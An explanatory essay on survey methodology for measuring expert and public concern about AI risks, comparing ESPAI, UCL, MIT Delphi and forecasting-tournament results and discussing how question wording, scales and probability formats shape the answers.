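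A tick gives even less information than a concern rating, because "could" only requires that a harm be possible. A researcher who thinks cybercrime with AI is certain and one who gives it a 2% chance can both tick the box. People who tick the same boxes can also have very different overall attitudes to AI. 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

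The second was the open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which received 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that sorts texts into topics automatically, but it didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories, or codes. The team discussed and refined these, then coded all the answers. They ended up with 51 codes and gave some answers as many as three.

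Malicious use was the most common code, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, which the paper's abstract gives as 3%. A further 1.4% said nothing worried them, and 1.0% were most worried that AI progress might slow down.

These percentages depend on the coders' judgement. For instance, O'Donovan and colleagues define "malicious use" as intentional harm and "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use. Their example of misuse is the answer "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". "The wrong hands" could just as well mean criminals, so another coder might have filed the answer under malicious use.

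The figure for existential risk is especially sensitive to how the categories are defined. Separate codes cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). ESPAI's extinction questions, by contrast, count permanent and severe disempowerment together with extinction. Combined with existential risk, the four separate codes would cover 12.0% of answers if no answer had more than one of the five, which is more than malicious use, but only 4.0% if the codes overlapped as much as possible.

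The higher figure surely overstates concern about existential risk, since the example given for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which doesn't express a fear of extinction. Even at 12%, the great majority of researchers would be more worried about something else. But whether existential risk ranks near the top of the list or in the middle depends partly on how finely the team divided its categories.

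The answers also varied with whether respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, as about half (51%) did. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% against 10%). A researcher who thinks artificial general intelligence will never exist has no reason to put its dangers first, however severe they would be.

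### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. In ESPAI's 2023 round, however, the median probability given for human extinction or something similar was 5% on most versions of the question. Both results can be right, because the UCL figure is the share of people who put existential risk before all other worries, not an estimate of how likely it is.

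A group of 100 researchers could all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction, yet only three might name it as their greatest worry. The other 97 might name job losses, fraud or surveillance, which they consider much more likely or expect much sooner. If all 100 instead put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the same three still named it, the share naming extinction would still be 3%, although the median probability would be fifty times lower.

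ESPAI's results show a similar gap. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe ranks seventh of eleven scenarios in the chart of concern ratings, below bias and inequality. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, so the comparison is inexact. But it suggests that a group of researchers can give extinction a median probability of 5% and still find several other harms more concerning.

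This may seem an odd way to worry, because a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 400 million lives, more than almost any other harm on these lists could cause. Someone who believed the 5% figure and ranked harms by expected loss should name extinction first.

At least two explanations are possible. ESPAI's extinction questions cover either a hundred years or all future time, and people may worry more about what they expect to see in their own careers. Some respondents may also write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" without ever having thought through what the number implies. In that case, the 3% would be a reason to take the 5% less literally.

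The two surveys can't settle this, because they reached different people at different times. ESPAI's individual answers could help, since every respondent was asked for the probability of an extremely bad outcome and many also rated the eleven scenarios. If those who answered 20% were no more concerned about AI systems with the wrong goals than those who answered 1%, it would be hard to believe the probabilities meant much to respondents.

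### Choosing three concerns out of 24

In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to choose, from 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. This format falls between a rating scale and a question about the single greatest worry. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

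If the experts had picked their top three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them. The leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as that, and nearly three quarters of the experts left it out.

Much of the difference between surveys comes from how many harms a respondent is allowed to choose, as the results for false information show:

| Question | Result for false information |
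|---|---|
| ESPAI: how much concern does it deserve? | 86% "substantial" or "extreme" |
| UCL: which harms could AI cause? | Among the three most often ticked |
| UCL: what one thing most worries you? | 8.8% |
| MIT Delphi: which three risks concern you most? | 22.1% chose disinformation and influence |

The MIT study also divides the subject more finely than the other studies do, with separate entries for deliberate disinformation, false information that AI systems spread inadvertently, and the loss of a shared sense of reality. An expert worried about the whole subject would have had to use all three choices to cover it.

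The ranking of top concerns doesn't always match the ranking by severity. The largest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues mention is for overreliance and unsafe use, which came eighth among top concerns but twentieth in severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that risks outside a person's expertise may come easily to mind. Every expert could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only experts on the subject rated its severity. Most of the other experts have probably watched a colleague or student accept a chatbot's wrong answer, and this may have made the risk seem larger to them than it does to those who study it. If so, experts who didn't rate its severity should have chosen it more often than those who did. The study's data are public, so anyone could compare the two groups.

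Second, experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The scale defines its levels by effects such as deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions. Overreliance might make millions of people slightly worse at thinking for themselves, which is hard to place on that scale. The UCL survey gives this explanation some support. Without a list to prompt them, 3.3% of its respondents were most worried about overuse, 3.0% about uncritical use and 2.3% about people losing skills, so the worry isn't peculiar to the MIT study's format. Salience could still explain it, though, because most of those respondents weren't specialists in overreliance either.

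The wording of the question may also have contributed. Experts were asked which risks they were most concerned would cause harm within five years, and this wording favours harms that are nearly certain and already under way. An expert could choose overreliance because it is sure to do some harm by 2030, even though it is unlikely to be catastrophic. If this is right, other everyday harms, such as loss of privacy, should also tend to rank higher in concern than in severity.

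Finally, the rankings could differ even if the same people had answered both questions and meant the same thing each time, because one ranking uses averages and the other counts choices. Suppose a fifth of experts rate overreliance 5 out of 5 for severity and the rest rate it 2. Its average is 2.6, which puts it near the bottom of the severity ranking. But if everyone who rates it 5 also picks it as a top-three concern, it comes near the top of the other ranking, with 20% of experts choosing it. A risk that everyone rates 3.5 would rank well above it on severity but might not be in anyone's top three. Ranks also exaggerate small gaps. The risks ranked first and fifth for severity are only 0.05 points apart on the five-point scale.

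### When "extreme" means different things

Even if a survey asked about severity alone, respondents could mean different things by the same word. One researcher might reserve "extreme" for threats on the scale of nuclear war, while another uses it for anything that could change the result of an election. Some people also avoid the ends of any scale, while others choose them readily. The UCL survey was only in English, but its respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and "substantial" may sound stronger to some of them than to others.

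ESPAI reduced this problem in some of its likelihood questions by putting numbers beside the words, such as "even chance (41-60%)", but "substantial concern" has no natural range of numbers.

A researcher who rates false information "extreme" and bias "a little" is more concerned about false information, whatever the words mean to them. Comparisons between people are less reliable. If 60% of women and 50% of men rated a scenario "extreme", women might be more concerned about it or might simply use the word more freely. The same doubt applies to comparisons between countries and to any claim about how concerned researchers are overall, such as the 86% figure for false information.

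#### Anchoring vignettes

One remedy is to have respondents also rate a few invented cases on the same scale as the real question. These cases, called anchoring vignettes, give everyone the same facts, so differences in the ratings show how each person uses the scale. For a concern scale, each vignette would have to state the likelihood, the damage and the timing. A minor case might be "AI-written hoaxes are certain to cost investors $100 million next year", and a serious one "There is an even chance that an AI-assisted attack will kill 100,000 people within five years".

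Suppose two researchers both rate false information "substantial":

| | Minor vignette | Major vignette | False information | False information compared with the vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | A little | Substantial | Substantial | As concerning as the major one |
| Second researcher | Substantial | Extreme | Substantial | As concerning as the minor one |

The analyst replaces each person's word with the position in the last column. Two vignettes give five possible positions: below the minor one, level with it, between the two, level with the major one, and above it. After this correction, the first researcher is much more concerned about false information than the second, although both ticked the same box.

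The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues developed the method to compare answers between countries. In results published in 2004, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. When the team used vignettes to correct for differences in how the two groups used the scale, the order reversed.

The correction assumes that people understand the vignettes in the same way and apply the same standards to them as to the real question. When the question is about concern, there may also be two reasons for the same rating. The second researcher may have rated the hoaxes "substantial" because they use the word loosely, or because they think losing $100 million matters a great deal. In the second case, the correction would wrongly treat a disagreement about values as a difference in vocabulary. Vignettes are therefore safer for severity, where a survey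 can ask how much damage a harm does without asking how much anyone should care. A four-point scale is also somewhat coarse for the method, because a respondent who rates both vignettes "extreme" gives the analyst almost no information for making the correction.

#### Best-worst scaling

Another remedy is to drop the rating scale and use best-worst scaling. Respondents see a small set of harms, choose the most and the least worrying, and then do the same with other sets. Adam Finn and Jordan Louviere used the method in 1992 to compare public concern about food safety with concern about other issues.

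ESPAI's eleven scenarios would suit it well. They fit into eleven sets of five, arranged so that each scenario appears five times and meets every other scenario exactly twice. Within a set, the two choices settle seven of the ten possible comparisons, because the most worrying scenario beats the other four and the remaining three all beat the least worrying one. A simple score for each scenario is the number of times a respondent picked it as most worrying minus the number of times they picked it as least worrying:

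$$\text{score} = \text{times most worrying} - \text{times least worrying}$$

Each harm's score ranges from −5 to +5. If a respondent picks false information as most worrying in four of the five sets it appears in, and never as least worrying, it scores 4. Respondents don't have to decide what "extreme" means, and they can't rate every harm as extreme. Answering eleven sets would take longer than giving eleven ratings, but a survey as large as ESPAI could show each respondent just a few of the sets.

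However, the scores are only relative. A researcher who is extremely concerned about all eleven scenarios and one who is only slightly concerned about them would give identical answers if both put the scenarios in the same order. A survey would still need a rating or a probability to measure how concerned researchers are.

The concern questions in ESPAI's 2023 round, the UCL survey and the MIT Delphi used neither method. The MIT study's top-three question comes closest to best-worst scaling, but experts chose once from the whole list and never said which risks worried them least. Best-worst scaling wouldn't separate likelihood, severity and imminence if designers asked only which scenario is most worrying. They could separate the three by asking which scenario in each set is most likely, which would do the most damage and which would come first.

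## Asking how likely a harm is

Best-worst scaling only ranks harms, so distinguishing a 60% chance from a 1% chance requires asking respondents how probable they think a harm is. Surveys have asked respondents to agree or disagree that a harm is plausible, choose a word such as "unlikely" or a range of percentages, write a percentage in a blank box, or give odds in the form "1 in X". The format matters most for harms that people consider very unlikely, because some formats don't distinguish a 4% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

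### Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible

In the simplest format, researchers agree or disagree with a statement. In 2022, Michael and colleagues used it to ask computational linguists whether it was plausible that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed and 64% disagreed.

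Respondents could differ on how probable a catastrophe must be to count as "plausible", so the 36% doesn't show how probable they thought it was. Suppose all 100 researchers in one field put the chance at 5%, and 36 of them think 5% is enough to count as plausible. In another field, 36 of 100 researchers put the chance at 60% and the rest put it at zero. Both fields would produce 36% agreement, although only the second is divided over how likely the catastrophe is.

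It is also hard to tell why 64% disagreed. The statement contains two hedges, "plausible" and "could", so anyone who gave the catastrophe even a 1% chance could have agreed with it. Either most respondents thought the chance was close to zero, or many took "plausible" to mean something like "reasonably likely". Others may have disagreed because of the cause it specified. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could reject the statement, since the terrorists would be making the decisions.

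Repeating the survey wouldn't fully solve this, because a rise in agreement to 50% could mean either that researchers had raised their estimates or that AI catastrophes had come to sound less like science fiction. The format can show that more than a handful of people in a field take a danger seriously, but not how large they think the danger is.

### Choosing a word

Words such as "unlikely" express degrees of likelihood, but people disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gives a well-known example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent took this to mean about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

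The ranges that ESPAI prints beside such words reduce this problem, but they are wide. In 2023 the survey asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of the respondents, 26% chose "very unlikely" (under 10%) and 35% chose "unlikely" (10–40%), so the median respondent's estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The lowest category is even less informative, since "very unlikely" covers both a 9% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance.

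Printing numerical ranges next to words such as "very likely" seems to help readers interpret them as intended. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) had people read sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which officially defines such words numerically. Readers' interpretations were closer to those definitions when the sentence included the numbers than when they had to consult a separate table.

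Using words for probabilities also causes a problem for risk surveys, because people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) used statements in which a doctor warns a patient about a medical problem. People's numerical interpretations of the doctor's words depended on both how common they thought the problem was and how serious it was. These two effects are hard to separate because serious illnesses tend to be rarer than minor ones. For *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner therefore wrote stories that varied how severe an environmental danger was but not how common it was. Readers still gave the same expression a higher number when the outcome was worse.

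A survey that uses words without numbers can't fully separate likelihood from severity. If "a slight chance" means a higher probability for a pandemic than for a faulty hiring tool, a researcher who puts both at 15% might choose a weaker phrase for the pandemic. An analyst who assumes that the words mean the same thing for every harm would then conclude that the researcher thinks the pandemic is less likely. Readers of the analyst's report might make the opposite mistake and take "a slight chance" of a pandemic to mean a higher probability than the researcher had in mind.

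The effect may be weaker in surveys than in these experiments, which tested how people interpret somebody else's warning. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert suggest in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006) that listeners suspect a doctor of softening bad news, so they raise their estimate of the probability. A researcher filling in an anonymous form has nobody to soften the news for. But this may not explain the whole effect, and printing numbers beside the words is an easy precaution.

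### Choosing a range of percentages

A survey can also use probability ranges as the answer options. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this with one of ESPAI's extinction questions in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their respondents were the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents chose from seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%", and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

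Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was the 40–60% range. The median among AI researchers in ESPAI had been 5%. Most of this gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such a talk. Kestin and Soares also mention the added assumption, the format and more than two years of AI progress as possible reasons.

The ranges could have raised the answers. Five of the seven start at 20% or higher, and people often treat the middle of a list as the normal answer. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed this in 1985 by asking Germans how much television they watched. Of those given mostly short times to choose from, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours a day, compared with 38% of those given mostly long times.

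Ranges also distort averages. Kestin and Soares coded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so "Under 5%" became 2.5%. If someone thought the chance was one in a million, the average would have included a figure 25,000 times higher. This hardly mattered for an audience that mostly gave high answers, but it would greatly distort the average for a group of sceptics.

Their form printed words beside the ranges too, and defined them differently from ESPAI. A 7% chance is "unlikely" on their scale and "very unlikely" on ESPAI's. The table shows how four beliefs would come out in each format:

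| What the respondent believes | ESPAI's words | Kestin and Soares's ranges | Blank box | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Very unlikely | Under 5% | 0.0001%, or perhaps 0% or 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 4% | Very unlikely | Under 5% | 4%, or perhaps 5% | 1 in 25 |
| 10% | Unlikely | 5–20% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| One in three | Unlikely | 20–40% | 33%, or perhaps 30% | 1 in 3 |

### ESPAI's three extinction questions

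Respondents answer ESPAI's direct questions about extinction in a blank box. Each question begins "What probability do you put on" and asks about something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 survey randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. About half got the broad question, and about a quarter got each of the others.

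| Version | Cause in the question | Respondents in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Respondents in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "future AI advances" | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances", with the outcome "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

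AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 round gives no figures for these questions.

Grace and colleagues describe the last column both as the share of people who gave "at least" 10% and as the share who gave "greater than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control question, its median would also have been above 10%.

The medians for the broad and loss-of-control questions differ by a factor of two, but the shares of respondents who gave at least 10% are much closer, at 47% and 51%. Most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few respondents in every hundred change their answer. The broad and hundred-year questions have the same median, even though the share who gave at least 10% was six points lower for the hundred-year question. A lower share is to be expected, because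 a catastrophe within a hundred years is only one of the possibilities the broad question covers.

### When a part seems likelier than the whole

The loss-of-control question should also have had lower answers than the broad one, or at most equal answers. If humans can't control an advanced AI system and this leads to extinction, then AI advances have led to extinction. The broad question also covers other routes, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons that remain under human control. For any one person with coherent beliefs,

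$$P(\text{extinction through loss of control of AI}) \leq P(\text{extinction through AI})$$

In a group of such people, everyone who gives at least 10% to the part also gives at least 10% to the whole. The share giving at least 10% therefore can't be larger for the part, and the median can't be higher. In both 2022 and 2023, however, the loss-of-control question had the higher median.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have been similar on average in their countries, jobs and views about AI. Differences in belief between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain their different answers. If respondents had chosen their own question, the more worried ones might have picked the one about loss of control.

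But random groups can still differ by chance. If researchers had answered both questions the same way, a gap of four points or more between groups of 1,321 and 661 people would appear about one time in ten. The matching result in 2022 makes chance a less likely explanation, although the groups that year were small. The pattern is probably real, but the doubled median makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

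Random assignment also means that no one answered both questions, so the survey can't identify any respondent whose beliefs are incoherent. If the four-point gap is real and respondents took the questions literally, at least 4% of them would have given 10% or more to loss of control and less than 10% to AI as a whole. The true share who would contradict themselves could be far higher. The gap doesn't count people whose contradictory answers would both fall on the same side of 10%, and it is narrowed by people who would give less than 10% to loss of control and 10% or more to AI as a whole, which is not a contradiction.

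The randomisation also doesn't explain why the answers differ. One possible reason is that the loss-of-control question names a mechanism, and added detail can make an event seem more probable, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Or some respondents may have misread the question. They were asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", and may have given the probability that such an inability would cause extinction if it arose. Someone who gives loss of control a 20% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if it happens, should answer 10%. If they misread the question this way, they would answer 50%, and their beliefs would still be consistent.

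In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace reasons that if some researchers give at least 5% to extinction within a hundred years, and others give at least 5% to a specific version of the problem, the whole group must give at least 5% to extinction from AI at any time. This logic is correct for coherent beliefs. Applied to the loss-of-control question, however, it would raise the group's median for the broad question to 10%, even though the 1,321 people who answered the broad question had a median of 5%. Lowering the answer for loss of control would restore coherence equally well. The 5% figure is safer because respondents gave it when asked the broad question directly, so it doesn't depend on this reasoning.

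A survey can avoid the problem by asking the same people about the part and the whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that asked panelists for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, first from any cause and then from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 10% chance of one from AI. The institute also divided each respondent's answer for AI by their answer for any cause. A result above 100% would have meant that the respondent had contradicted themselves. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI.

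People who see both questions together can adjust one answer to fit the other, so consistent answers may show only that they noticed how the questions are related. ESPAI's method is better for detecting the effects of wording, while LEAP's is better for getting usable estimates of both quantities.

### When 50% means "don't know"

A number written in a blank box may not express a probability, even though it looks precise. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people often write 50% when they have no idea, because "fifty-fifty" is a common way of saying that. An answer of 50% could therefore come from a researcher who has weighed the arguments and thinks extinction is as likely as survival, or from one who has never thought about it.

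ESPAI's verbal scale has a similar option. When asked whether AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years by doing nearly all research, the median respondent chose "even chance (41–60%)". Some of those who chose it may have meant that they didn't know.

If some respondents write 50% because they don't know, this would affect the mean answer to the extinction questions much more than the median. Kestin and Soares give the mean answer to ESPAI's broad question as 16.2%. Suppose a tenth of respondents wrote 50% for this reason. Their answers would account for 5 of the 16.2 points, and the mean of everyone else would be about 12.4%.

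The median would probably stay at 5%. Removing a tenth of the respondents, all from above the median, would make the original 45th percentile the new median. According to AI Impacts, that percentile is also 5% when the three versions are combined.

Surveys can ask people what they meant by 50%. The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, follows some answers of 50% by asking whether the respondent thinks the outcomes are equally likely or is just unsure. A similar question would add a few seconds to ESPAI, and only for people who write 50%.

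### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most AI researchers have little practice in giving probabilities, so trained forecasters might use the blank box better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with subject specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They forecast a range of dangers, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

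Grace and colleagues list each group's median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The intervals show how uncertain each median is, given how few people were in each group.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

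The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', though the AI experts' interval is very wide. In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, about the results. In the private forecasts that opened the tournament, superforecasters had given 0.5% and AI experts 6%. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio only fell from twelve to about eight. Karger called the persuasion "largely a wash" and warned that news during those months might have caused some of the change in forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

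The gap was smaller for less extreme outcomes. Experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, experts gave 20% and superforecasters 9%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure is only approximate, but it suggests that experts saw about a 30% chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, while superforecasters saw about 11%. Much of their disagreement seems to have been about whether humanity would survive such a catastrophe.

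Superforecasters are sometimes more pessimistic about AI than experts. In the 2026 LEAP survey, panelists estimated the probability that AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Any claim that superforecasters are less worried about AI than experts therefore needs to specify the size of the harm.

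#### How accurate the forecasters were

The tournament also included short-term questions, which allowed the organisers to check the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. This is some reason to think the tournament's estimates of AI risk were too low, since forecasters tend to associate faster progress with more danger. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at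 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The accuracy check can't show whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate of extinction risk. Among the experts, the institute found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the question either, because both groups thought AI was very unlikely to have caused human extinction by then. We will observe only one outcome, and it would take hundreds of comparable cases to distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk by counting outcomes.

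### Six orders of magnitude

The organisers put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The public's median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then went back to these people and changed two features of the question. They provided eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians collapsed:

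| Extinction by 2100 | Median percentage | Median with examples and "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

Each answer fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. The same people answered both times, so differences between groups can't explain the fall. But the organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, so the medians don't show how much each change contributed.

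One explanation is that people use small percentages loosely to mean "unlikely". Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and, when pressed on whether that meant zero, replied, as Karger remembers it, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Many forecasters would find 15% alarming. Similarly, a member of the public who writes 2% may mean "very unlikely" without having compared 2% with any other risk.

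The opposite explanation is that the examples lowered the answers. People who see a list of rare events may infer that their answer belongs among them. Karger's team tested this by removing the rarest events from the list, and found that several respondents chose the lowest number available. These people may have wanted to say that extinction was as unlikely as anything could be, whatever the list contained. If so, neither "1 in 30 million" nor 2% measures what respondents believed.

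#### Grace's reply

If researchers treat percentages in the same way, ESPAI's median of 5% might really mean one in a million. Grace considers this in the *FAQ* and thinks it unlikely to be a big issue. Her first argument is that somebody who believes the risk is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1% and has no obvious reason to write 5%. This is a good reply to the idea that people round tiny probabilities up. However, half of the public sample gave 5% or more for extinction from any cause, and in the new format half of the same people gave 1 in 15 million or less. Some people evidently can write 5% and later endorse a figure hundreds of thousands of times lower, which rounding can't explain.

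Grace's argument from the other answers is stronger. She asks what 10% and 50% mean if 5% secretly means less than 1%. On the broad question, 47% of researchers gave at least 10%. If they all meant it, but the 53% who answered below 10% all meant one in a million, the median would fall to one in a million. Researchers would then be split into two camps with nobody in between, which is hard to believe. Even then, the mean would be at least 10.9%, because answers below 10% from 53% of respondents can contribute at most 5.3 points to the original mean of 16.2%.

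She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who haven't. If a little reflection on rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, those who had reflected most would probably give the lowest numbers. This is relevant but not decisive, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

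Finally, Grace notes that she knows of only one such result, and that answers in the new format may be no more reliable than ordinary ones. Karger's follow-up supports the second point, since some answers depended on which examples people saw. There is also evidence that experts can use very small percentages when they mean them. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%, assuming slow AI progress. But LEAP's panelists forecast regularly, while ESPAI's respondents may never have written down a probability of extinction before.

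The experiment is therefore a strong reason to distrust small percentages from the public, but a weaker one to distrust those from AI researchers. It doesn't justify replacing ESPAI's 5% with one in 30 million. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the format on experts or superforecasters, so the size of the effect among them was unknown.

#### Testing the format

Nobody can check which format gives better estimates of extinction, but researchers can check which works better for rare events with known frequencies. Karger demonstrated this during the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said that the correct answer was around 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, but Karger said that some formats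 also produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others in early results from a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred people.

ESPAI could test the format by randomly dividing AI researchers into three groups. One would get the usual question, another would first see examples of mostly rare events, and the third would first see examples spread evenly from common to very rare. If the median stayed near 5% in all three groups, Grace's confidence in it would be justified. If the median shifted with the examples, the survey would still show that many researchers don't rule extinction out, but its percentages would be a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

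## Asking how severe a harm would be

Most harms in AI surveys could be small or large, so designers have to specify which size a probability refers to. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues instead described five levels of harm and had experts estimate the probability of each.

### Rating one risk

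An expert on cyberattacks began by reading the definition of "weapons & cyberattacks", which covers people using AI to write malware, to develop weapons or to cause mass harm with them. The expert then consulted a severity rubric, a table that describes each of the five levels in ten areas of harm. The areas are physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Saeri and colleagues adapted the rubric from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and from scales by the researcher Simon Mylius. Four of the ten areas look like this:

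| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
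| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy in a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian lock-in | A state that watches everyone, or the end of privacy worldwide |

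MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts to assume "business as usual" and judge "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from the risk between 2025 and 2030. Experts answered by distributing 100 points across the five levels. If several kinds of harm were possible, the highest level counted, so an attack that hurts nobody but costs $500 million is "severe".

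An expert might put 10 points on "minor", 45 on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic", giving catastrophe a 20% chance. Saeri and colleagues asked for a distribution because a single rating of "substantial" would not show that chance.

The expert then repeated the task for a second scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. In the first scenario, business as usual, they keep their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI.

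### What the experts answered

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. Mean severity is the average level, from 1 to 5, weighted by the points respondents gave each level. The chance of catastrophe is the average number of points they gave level 5, shown with a 95% confidence interval.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
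|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

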